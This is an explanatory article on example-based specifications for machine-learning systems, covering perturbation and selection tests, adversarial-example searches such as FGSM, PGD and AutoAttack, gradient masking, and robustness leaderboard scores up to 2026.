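# Example-based specifications for AI systems: tests made by perturbing data and by selecting it

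## What an example-based specification is

An example-based specification is a set of test inputs, each with an expected answer, that stands in for a property people want a machine-learning system to have. The property may be robustness (the system keeps working when its inputs change in ways that should not matter), fairness towards different groups of people, or the ability to handle inputs larger than any in its training data. Developers cannot measure such a property directly, so they gather inputs on which a system with the property would behave in a known way, run the system on them, and count how often it behaves that way. They often make the inputs by altering samples they already have, such as by adding faint noise to photographs. They can also select existing samples that bear on the property, such as the largest in a collection, without altering them.

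### Trained models and the task metric

Unlike an ordinary program, which does what its instructions specify, a machine-learning system gets its behaviour largely from data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) highlights this difference for engineers who have to certify aircraft, trains and cars. In supervised learning, developers pair each input with its correct answer, called the label. For example, they might pair each photograph with the name of the animal in it. Training adjusts the numerical parameters of a function until its outputs match the labels as closely as the procedure allows. The function with its final parameters is the trained model.

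A model could memorise its training pairs, so developers hold back some of the data and test the model on it. Accuracy is the share of these held-out samples that the model gets right. The task metric is accuracy, or a similar score suited to the task, measured on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

A model can score well on a task metric and still completely lack a property somebody cares about. Suppose that 2% of the sentences in a held-out set contain a negation. A sentiment classifier that gets every one of them wrong and everything else right scores 98%. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, likewise distinguish representative held-out sets, which measure average correctness well, from separate test suites, which are for phenomena that are rare in general data. An average can also hide inconsistency. Kelly,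 Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 current language models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question.

The third weakness is that held-out data come from the same source as the training data. If every training photograph shows a street in daylight, so does every held-out photograph, and the task metric does not measure performance on streets at night. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. For language systems, a change of dialect or genre can cause one, and for vision systems, a change of lighting or camera. Example-based specifications usually work by deliberately producing a distribution shift of a chosen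 kind.

### From requirement to specification

Software engineering already had a vocabulary for the gap between a wanted property and a test of it. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, places requirements in the world and specifications at the boundary between the world and the machine. The customer for a lift wants the car to come to the floor where somebody has pressed a button. The controller cannot move the car itself; it can switch a motor and read some sensors, and the specification covers only those signals. Jackson writes the relation between the two as

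$$E, S \vdash R$$

that is, the requirement R must follow from the specification S together with E, a set of assertions about the environment. One such assertion in the lift is that the car rises another eight inches after the motor switches off. Should a worn part make that false, the controller would still meet its specification to the letter while passengers stepped out at the wrong height.

van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, gives a case where the false assertion is easier to miss. A car's handbrake should release when the driver wants to start. The controller has no access to what the driver wants, so the engineers reason that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, and that pressing the accelerator raises the engine speed. They specify that the brake releases when engine speed goes up. On a hot day the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, and the brake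 lets go with nobody intending to drive off. A similar slip may lie behind an Airbus A320 incident at Warsaw, where the braking logic seems to have equated turning wheels with a moving aircraft. On a wet runway the wheels can skim the water without turning.

Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to learned systems in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*. "The classifier is robust" is a requirement, while "the classifier gets 90% of these altered photographs right" is a measurement against a specification. Developers rarely write down the environment assertion that connects the two, which is that the alterations in the test resemble the changes the classifier will meet in use and that the original labels still apply to the altered photographs.

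Anyone can check a lift's requirements by looking, but fairness and robustness are what social scientists call constructs, abstractions that researchers can only infer from something observable. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many of the known harms of automated decisions come from a mismatch between a construct and the measure used for it. For example, the British benefits system Universal Credit measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month window. Someone paid a £1,000 monthly salary on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. The arithmetic was right, but the window was a poor way to measure monthly income.

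Current tests of language models have a similar problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models in the same order. For safety concepts such as bias and refusal, they often do not. In one item from BBQ, a widely reported bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that merely reasons badly, and accuracy rankings on BBQ track those on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format also predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. The paper interprets the weak correlations cautiously, since a concept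 like bias may have several parts that need not vary together. It also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could account for some of BBQ's link with reasoning. Even so, the BBQ item shows how a specification can fail to test its requirement even when no single question is wrong.

Benchmark developers do not always check for such a loss. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

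### Where the examples come from

Roth and colleagues divide specifications by how they express the property being tested. An example-based specification expresses it through the examples, and the score can be plain accuracy. A metric-based specification uses a formula instead and needs no additional examples. Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, is a metric-based specification that compares how often a model gives favourable predictions to members of different groups. Robustness can be specified either way, by counting correct answers on altered images or by computing the average size of the alteration needed to change the model's answer.

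A survey of 74 papers examined specification overfitting, where a system improves on one specification while its task metric or its other specifications get worse. Of these papers, 53 used example-based specifications, which came from five sources.

| Source of the examples | A case from the survey | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Images plus a small pattern, invisible to people, that changes the model's answer | 32 |
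| Selection | A graph collection with the smallest graphs for training and the largest for testing | 12 |
| Patterns | INT, a set of inequality theorems from a rule-based generator | 9 |
| People | CrowS-Pairs, sentences by crowdworkers that express or violate stereotypes | 6 |
| A model | Question-and-answer pairs from a language model, for training sturdier question-answering systems | 5 |

The last column adds up to 64 because some papers drew on several sources. The sources are also hard to separate cleanly. For example, paraphrasing an existing question alters a sample, but the survey classifies one well-known set of paraphrase tests as examples from people and from a model. The papers divide more clearly by property. Nearly all the fairness papers used formulas, while most of the robustness papers used examples, most often perturbed images.

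Roth and colleagues ran a keyword search of major conferences and journals in a computer-science bibliography and found 1,172 papers published between 2018 and mid-2023. They judged 442 of these relevant from their abstracts. They then took the five most cited papers per year in each of three areas (language, vision and everything else) and kept 74 after closer reading. The counts therefore describe influential papers, and the ratio of 32 to 12 is not an estimate of how common the two kinds of test are in practice. Taking equal numbers from each area also gives "everything else" more weight than its 12% share of the relevant papers, though the sample still includes little work on graphs. The search ended before most of today's language-model benchmarks existed.

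Bean and colleagues cover some of that later work, using conference papers up to 2024 and somewhat different categories. Authors wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused data from existing benchmarks in 42.6%, and generated items with language models in 31.2%, and these categories also overlap. The last figure is far higher than the older survey's five papers in 53, although the two samples are too different for a strict comparison. The closest category to selection is what Bean and colleagues call criterion sampling, in which authors filter a larger pool by an explicit rule, and 46.2% of the benchmarks used it at least partly. Another 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was available, a way of choosing examples that doesn't encode a property.

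### Graphs and message passing

Some of the clearest selection tests use graphs. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. A molecule can be treated as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a social network as one with people as nodes and friendships as edges. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours. Each node can have a list of numbers that describes it, for example by encoding the type of atom. Graphs in a single collection can range in size from molecules of a few atoms to compounds with thousands.

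A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that takes a graph as input, and most GNNs work by message passing. Every node starts with its own list of numbers. In each round, every node collects the current numbers of its neighbours, combines them into one message, and uses the message to update its own. In the notation of Buffelli, Liò and Vandin (2022), in *SizeShiftReg*, lightly simplified, the update for a node v in round ℓ is

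$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \Psi\big(h_v^{(\ell)},\; \Phi(\{h_u^{(\ell)} : u \in N(v)\})\big)$$

Here $h_v$ is node $v$'s list of numbers and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. Φ combines the neighbours' numbers in a way that ignores their order, for example by adding them. Ψ is the update function, usually a small trained neural network.

Suppose three nodes in a chain each start with the number 1, and both functions add. After one round, the end nodes hold 1 + 1 = 2 and the middle node holds 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. After two rounds, the ends hold 2 + 3 = 5 and the middle holds 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The first round gives each node information about its direct neighbours, and the second adds information about nodes two steps away, so the value at one end of the chain now depends on the node at the other end. To classify a whole graph, the network pools the final numbers of all the nodes, for instance by summing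 or averaging them, and computes a class from the result.

The same Φ and Ψ apply at every node, so the formula does not fix the number of nodes, and a GNN trained on graphs of twenty nodes will run on a graph of two thousand. But Buffelli and colleagues note that accuracy tends to fall when graph sizes differ from those in training.

### A common notation

Both kinds of test fit one scheme.

- A model f takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x).
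- A dataset D consists of pairs (x, y), where y is the correct answer. One part of it, $D_{train}$, is for training, and another, $D_{test}$, is held out.
- A rule T builds a test set T(D) from the dataset. It consists of m pairs (x′, b), each an input and an expected behaviour.
- The expected behaviour b is a condition on the output. Most often it is "f(x′) equals y". It can also be "f(x′) equals f(x)", which demands only that an alteration leave the answer as it was.
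- The score is the share of test cases in which the model meets the condition:

$$S(f, T) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_j) \text{ satisfies } b_j\big]$$

**1**[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Task accuracy is the special case in which T returns $D_{test}$ unchanged. If the alterations come from a search against a particular model, as with adversarial examples, the test set also depends on that model, and the rule becomes T(D, f).

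A dataset of eight small graphs is enough to write out both tests. The task is to decide whether a graph contains a closed loop (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The dataset has rings of three, four, five and nine nodes, chains of three, four and ten nodes, and a star in which one central node has four neighbours. The training set contains the rings of three and five and the chains of three and four. The ring of four and the star are held out for the task metric. The two largest graphs, the ring of nine and the chain of ten, are in neither set.

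| | Perturbation test | Selection test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule T | Attach one new node, by a single edge, to each held-out graph | Take the two largest graphs in D |
| Test set T(D) | (ring of 4 plus a node, 1), (star plus a node, 0) | (ring of 9, 1), (chain of 10, 0) |
| Expected behaviour | The label of the original graph | The label already in the dataset |
| Score of model A | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
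| Score of model B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Models A and B are two simple rules that training could plausibly produce. Model A reports a loop when every node has at least two neighbours. Model B reports a loop when the graph contains a ring of five nodes or fewer. Both are right on all four training graphs and both held-out graphs, so they get the same score on the task metric. Model A fails the test with the extra node, because a ring with a tail has one node with a single neighbour. Model B fails the test with the ring of nine, because that ring is too long for its rule. Each model passes the test that the other fails, so both tests are needed to catch both faults.

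Adding the new node neither creates nor breaks a loop, so the old label is certain to remain correct in this example. We can't prove the same for changes to photographs or sentences. The selection test avoids this problem because it takes its labels directly from the dataset, but it requires control over the training data. If the training graphs had included the ring of nine, the score would no longer measure performance on unfamiliar sizes. By contrast, the perturbation test can run on any finished model, regardless of its training data.

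## How adversarial perturbations are computed and scored

The perturbation test on the eight-graph dataset attached the same kind of extra node for every model. For each image, an adversarial test instead searches for the small change that most harms the tested model's answer. A poor search misses harmful changes and makes the model look more robust than it is. On several occasions, better searches have lowered the scores of published defences by tens of percentage points.

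### The search as a formula

An image classifier takes a list x of d pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and computes a score $z_k$ for every class k. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1, and the model predicts the most probable class. Its cross-entropy loss on an image with correct class y is

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y$$

A model that gives the correct class a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.3. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters. An adversarial search leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by changing the image:

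$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, and ε is the perturbation budget. If the model gets x + δ wrong, the search has produced an adversarial example. The formula assumes that y is still the right answer for the altered image.

The size of δ depends on the choice of distance. The two most common are

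$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between them. Limits on these distances allow different alterations. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values per image. Its usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing every value by the full 8 steps gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

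### The first searches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem the other way round. They set no budget, chose a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change that would make the model predict it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The smallest change $\delta$ that makes a typical neural network assign label $l$ to an input $x$ can't be computed exactly. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" therefore replaces the requirement that the network predict $l$ with a penalty, and minimises $c\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta, l)$. A larger $c$ keeps the change smaller but may leave the prediction as it was. The paper's method uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, with different values of $c$ to find a small change that works.

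The search succeeded on every sample the researchers tried, for every network. On AlexNet, a prominent image classifier of the time, changes averaging 0.0065, less than two brightness steps, made the network label correctly classified photographs "ostrich". Random noise is far less harmful. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

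Adversarial examples that fooled a small digit classifier every time caused errors in only 20.3% of cases on a still smaller network of the same type. They were still far more effective than random noise, which caused no errors on the second network even when it was somewhat stronger than the adversarial perturbations. But adversarial examples saved from one model make an easy test for the next, so evaluators have to repeat the search for each model they score.

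### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper method by starting from a linear model, whose worst case needs no search. Suppose a model computes the score s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. Adding δ to the image changes the score by

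$$w\cdot\delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

With an ℓ∞ budget, each $\delta_i$ can be anything between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The term $w_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$ and the full size ε, and it then equals $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The best choice overall is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), and it shifts the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

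To push the score down, the attacker subtracts the same δ.

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values. If the average size of a weight is 0.01, then $\|w\|_1$ is about 1,505. A budget of one brightness step, ε = 1/255, shifts the score by 1,505/255, or about 5.9. In logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of that size takes a model from 95% confidence in the right answer to 95% confidence in the wrong one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an ordinary image file discards any detail finer than one brightness step, so a sensible classifier should hardly react to such detail.

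Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the worst case. In the worst case, all 150,528 small contributions have the same sign, so the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the average weight size stays the same. It would grow more slowly if larger models had smaller weights.

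For a neural network, the weights of the linear model give way to the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Close to x, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\delta$$

The same argument then gives

$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, which the software for training networks already computes efficiently. In a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.25. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. Both budgets are much larger than the usual 8/255 (0.031), although Goodfellow and colleagues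 rescaled their CIFAR-10 data, so the 0.1 isn't on quite the same scale.

They took this success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, with kinks at the boundaries, so if the explanation were right, a photograph and its altered copy should share a region. The paper found that they do not, and that the network is less linear along the gradient sign direction than along a random one. The formula is exact for a linear score, but on a deep network it gives only a first guess, which a search can improve by recomputing the gradient as it goes.

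### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows.

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step η in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Move any value that is now outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
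5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with P for the projection,

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

For example, two pixels might have values of 100 and 252 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8, a step of 3 and a positive gradient for both. The first round raises them to 103 and 255. The second raises them to 106 and 258, and the projection lowers 258 to 255, the top of the scale. The third raises the first value to 109, one more than its budget allows, and the projection lowers it to 108. If the gradient for that value then turned negative, the next round would lower it to 105, a correction the single-step method cannot make.

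For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens δ to length ε whenever it is longer. Since the loss can have many peaks, evaluators often run the search from several random starts and keep the most harmful result.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) built this kind of search into training by fitting the model to the altered images. Croce and Hein (2020) report in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD became the most popular test among searches with full access to the model.

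### The smallest harmful change

PGD answers a yes-or-no question about one budget. A minimum-norm search looks for the smallest change that leads to any wrong answer:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

The subscript p denotes the distance the evaluator chose. For the linear model, finding the smallest perturbation again needs no search. The attacker has to move the score from s(x) to zero, and an ℓ∞ change of size ε can move it by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the smallest sufficient ε is $|s(x)|/\|w\|_1$. At 95% confidence the score is 2.94, so with the weights from the photograph example the smallest ε is 2.94/1,505, or about half a brightness step.

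Szegedy's penalty method was the first such search for neural networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) developed stronger searches for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances and for ℓ0, which counts how many values change. It used them to show that defensive distillation, which had withstood earlier searches, gave little protection. Newer methods adjust the size limit as they run. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adapts PGD in this way. The search uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the nearest wrong answer and takes that distance as its first limit. The limit shrinks towards the smallest successful change so far whenever the current image fools the model, and expands otherwise. The search returns the smallest change that worked.

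A minimum-norm search is harder to get right, but one run covers every budget. If the smallest change it finds for a photograph is 5/255, the photograph counts as a failure at 8/255 and a success at 4/255, though the search may have missed a smaller change that works.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test samples that the model classifies correctly under every alteration within the budget:

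$$RA(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D_{test}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{test}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every allowed } \delta\big]$$

The specification covers every perturbation within the budget, and no test can try them all. Even if pixel values could change only in whole brightness steps, a budget of 8/255 would allow up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

One adversarial example is enough to show that the model fails the condition for an image. If a search finds none, a harmful change may still exist within the budget, but evaluators count the image as correct. The score from an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

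Formal verification approaches the number from below. For the linear model, an image is provably safe if its score is further from zero than $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For a deep network, a verifier can compute ranges that are guaranteed to contain every score the network could produce within the budget. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack can succeed. The ranges are often wider than they need to be, so the verifier fails to prove the safety of some images that are in fact safe. The share of images with a proof is a lower bound:

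$$\text{share proved safe} \;\le\; RA(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \text{share that survives the attack}$$

The two bounds are close for one model in Croce and Hein's evaluation. Its developers trained it to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset in a way that made proofs possible. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the proofs guarantee correct classification for 93.32% of the test images, and the strongest attack leaves 93.96% correct, so the true value lies within a 0.64-point range. Croce and Hein's result shows that the 96.38% the developers had reported from their own attack was too high. Bounds this close were unusual. In 2020, models with proofs still did much worse than others on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, so most published scores had no useful lower bound.

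Proofs also depend on correct software. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark for verifiers that exposed bugs in three established tools. A buggy verifier can certify an image that an attack could break, which makes the supposed lower bound too high.

### Defences that hid their gradients

A gradient-based search for adversarial perturbations needs useful gradients. Some defences removed these gradients, on purpose or by accident, but left the model vulnerable to the perturbations. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients when the defence's design makes it unavoidable.

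*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes several ways a defence can do this. It can include an operation with no usable slope, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels, which gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. It can alter the image or the network at random on each run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it can pass the image through a network many times in sequence, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

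*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. It also gave ways around them. If an operation has no slope, the attacker can compute the gradient from a smooth approximation of the operation. If a defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a technique called Expectation over Transformation.

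Gradients can also vanish through ordinary rounding. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term nearly disappears. For example, if a model gives three classes the scores 10, 8 and 2, the first class has a probability of 88%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the model's decision on any image, but it reduces the probability of the second class to about $e^{-200}$. The number format that networks normally use stores a number this small as zero, so the computed gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

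Croce and Hein reproduced the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model that was 81.30% accurate on unaltered images. A gradient search on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, so the model looked almost immune. Dividing the model's scores by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Their full set of attacks lowered its accuracy to 40.22%.

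A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, whereas a black-box attack uses only its outputs. The white-box attack has more information, so it should do at least as well. If the black-box attack does better, *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats this as a strong sign of hidden gradients. Researchers had come to use five common symptoms of hidden gradients as a complete test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide their gradients without showing the usual symptoms.

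### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein thought part of the problem was how much evaluators could choose for themselves. PGD needs a step size, and the best one differs from model to model. The defence's developers usually chose it, and they had little reason to keep looking for a setting that would lower their own score. Even papers that tried to follow the published evaluation guidelines made mistakes.

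Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four searches with fixed settings. Two of them use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and it then continues from the best image so far. One of the two runs uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its basic form is

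$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores 10, 8 and 2, with the first class correct, the loss is −2/8, or −0.25. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/800, which is also −0.25, so rescaling can no longer hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

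The third search, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. An image counts as correct only if all four searches fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent papers on defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The result for the other model differed by 0.03 points from the figure its developers had reported, and they had used an attack that took far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack also lowered the scores of all nine models tested that had random components, by 5.9 to 37.7 points.

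The results for five of the CIFAR-10 defences show why one search is not enough. The numbers are percentages of images still classified correctly at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Defence | Original report | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (2018) | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Neural level sets (2019) | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
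| Bilateral adversarial training (2019) | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Alternative to softmax loss (2020) | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

The cross-entropy search almost never breaks the last model, but the DLR search breaks it on every image. Against k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the network's output jump abruptly, the gradient-free search does better than either gradient search, which is the warning sign described above. AutoAttack's figure of 18.5% was still too high, since it fell to 8.0% when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack more queries and restarts on a sample of 500 images.

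AutoAttack also changed the ranking of defenses. In the original reports, bilateral adversarial training was nearly 20 points better than PGD adversarial training from a year earlier, but after re-evaluation it was 17 points worse. PGD adversarial training had lost only three points, and the most robust models were generally variations on it.

A weaker attack still overstates the robustness of current models, though by less. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four adversarially trained models on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. The models scored 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher under a 100-step PGD attack than under AutoAttack. The best model scored 63.9% under PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

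Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and some later attacks are stronger. Talluri cites one from 2025 or earlier that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defences by correcting for a loss in which one term's gradient dominates the other's.

### RobustBench and the scores in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every model under the same budgets. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that it lists two numbers for each: the AutoAttack score and the lowest robust accuracy any known attack has achieved. The second number is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy and can fall as people find better attacks.

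Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the position in July 2026 for the two best-known ℓ∞ rankings.

| | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Models ranked | 98 | 30 |
| Highest robust accuracy | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Same model on unaltered images | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Average robust accuracy | 53.44% | 46.69% |

The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation had a robust accuracy of 59.53%, and the one ImageNet model they tested at 4/255 had 27.6%. Models have improved a lot since then, but about one CIFAR-10 photograph in four is still misclassified under changes of at most eight brightness steps. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet columns are not directly comparable, since ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and half the perturbation budget. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the ranking may lag behind research.

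*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a nominally higher score of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network of coupled oscillators, which are units that repeatedly adjust to their neighbours' states. Because the network starts each run from random internal states, Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models and averaged the gradient over 20 runs. They do not treat the score as comparable with RobustBench's. The score also warrants caution because the best earlier defence in their comparison, which scored 71.29% under the same kind of attack, cleans each image with a diffusion model before classifying it, and Talluri describes 2025 work in which the robustness of such defences collapsed once the attackers computed the gradients correctly. Habibi and colleagues did check for hidden gradients, using black-box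 attacks and adversarial examples from another network, but other groups have had little time to attack the model.

### From one budget to a whole curve

The leaderboard reports robust accuracy at one budget per ranking, and nothing about 8/255 makes it the right one for every purpose. A minimum-norm search can supply the whole curve. If d(x) is the size of the smallest harmful change found for image x, with d(x) = 0 for images that the model already gets wrong, then

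$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D_{test}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{test}} \mathbf{1}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big]$$

gives the measured robust accuracy at every budget. The true smallest change can only be smaller than the one a search has found, so the curve is an upper bound at every point, just like a single score.

Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest change that any of them found for each image. They measured computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network. They divided a fixed number of queries among the attacks by repeatedly giving more to the attack with the greatest expected improvement per query. They chose the division using 17 models and tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

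At the standard ℓ2 budgets, the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 test models with only 4,000 queries per image. With 12,000 queries, its robust accuracies were 1.5 points lower on average, and so closer to the true values. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, which the main leaderboards use, the combination used more queries than AutoAttack but matched or beat it on only five of the 13 models and was 0.2 points worse on average. A difference that small would hardly change the ℓ∞ scores on the leaderboards.

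The ranking of models depends on the budget as well as the attack. On ImageNet, one model led another by 53.9% to 45.2% at the standard 4/255 but fell behind it at larger budgets. As the ℓ2 budget varied on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. Some movement is inevitable, because models rank by ordinary accuracy when the budget is near zero. To avoid choosing a single budget, Scionis and colleagues rank models by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. One CIFAR-10 model that came third of 20 at 8/255, with 66.7%, came first by this measure.

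That model also shows that a good score under one distance does not imply a good score under another. Its developers trained it for ℓ∞ changes. The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it permits large changes to a few pixels. Under ℓ1, the model's robust accuracy was 7.8% at the standard budget of 12. A model trained for ℓ1 changes had 51.7% robust accuracy at that budget, but only 35.7% at the standard ℓ∞ budget.

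Curves can also save computing time. More queries can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, there is little point in running the rest. But the older model's curve is also an upper bound, so an attack from outside the collection could still lower it and reverse the order.

All the attacks in the collection follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues accept that their method will incorrectly evaluate defences that hide gradients, and they suggest adding black-box searches. AutoAttack already includes one, Square Attack, which exposed the weakness of the k-winners-take-all defence.

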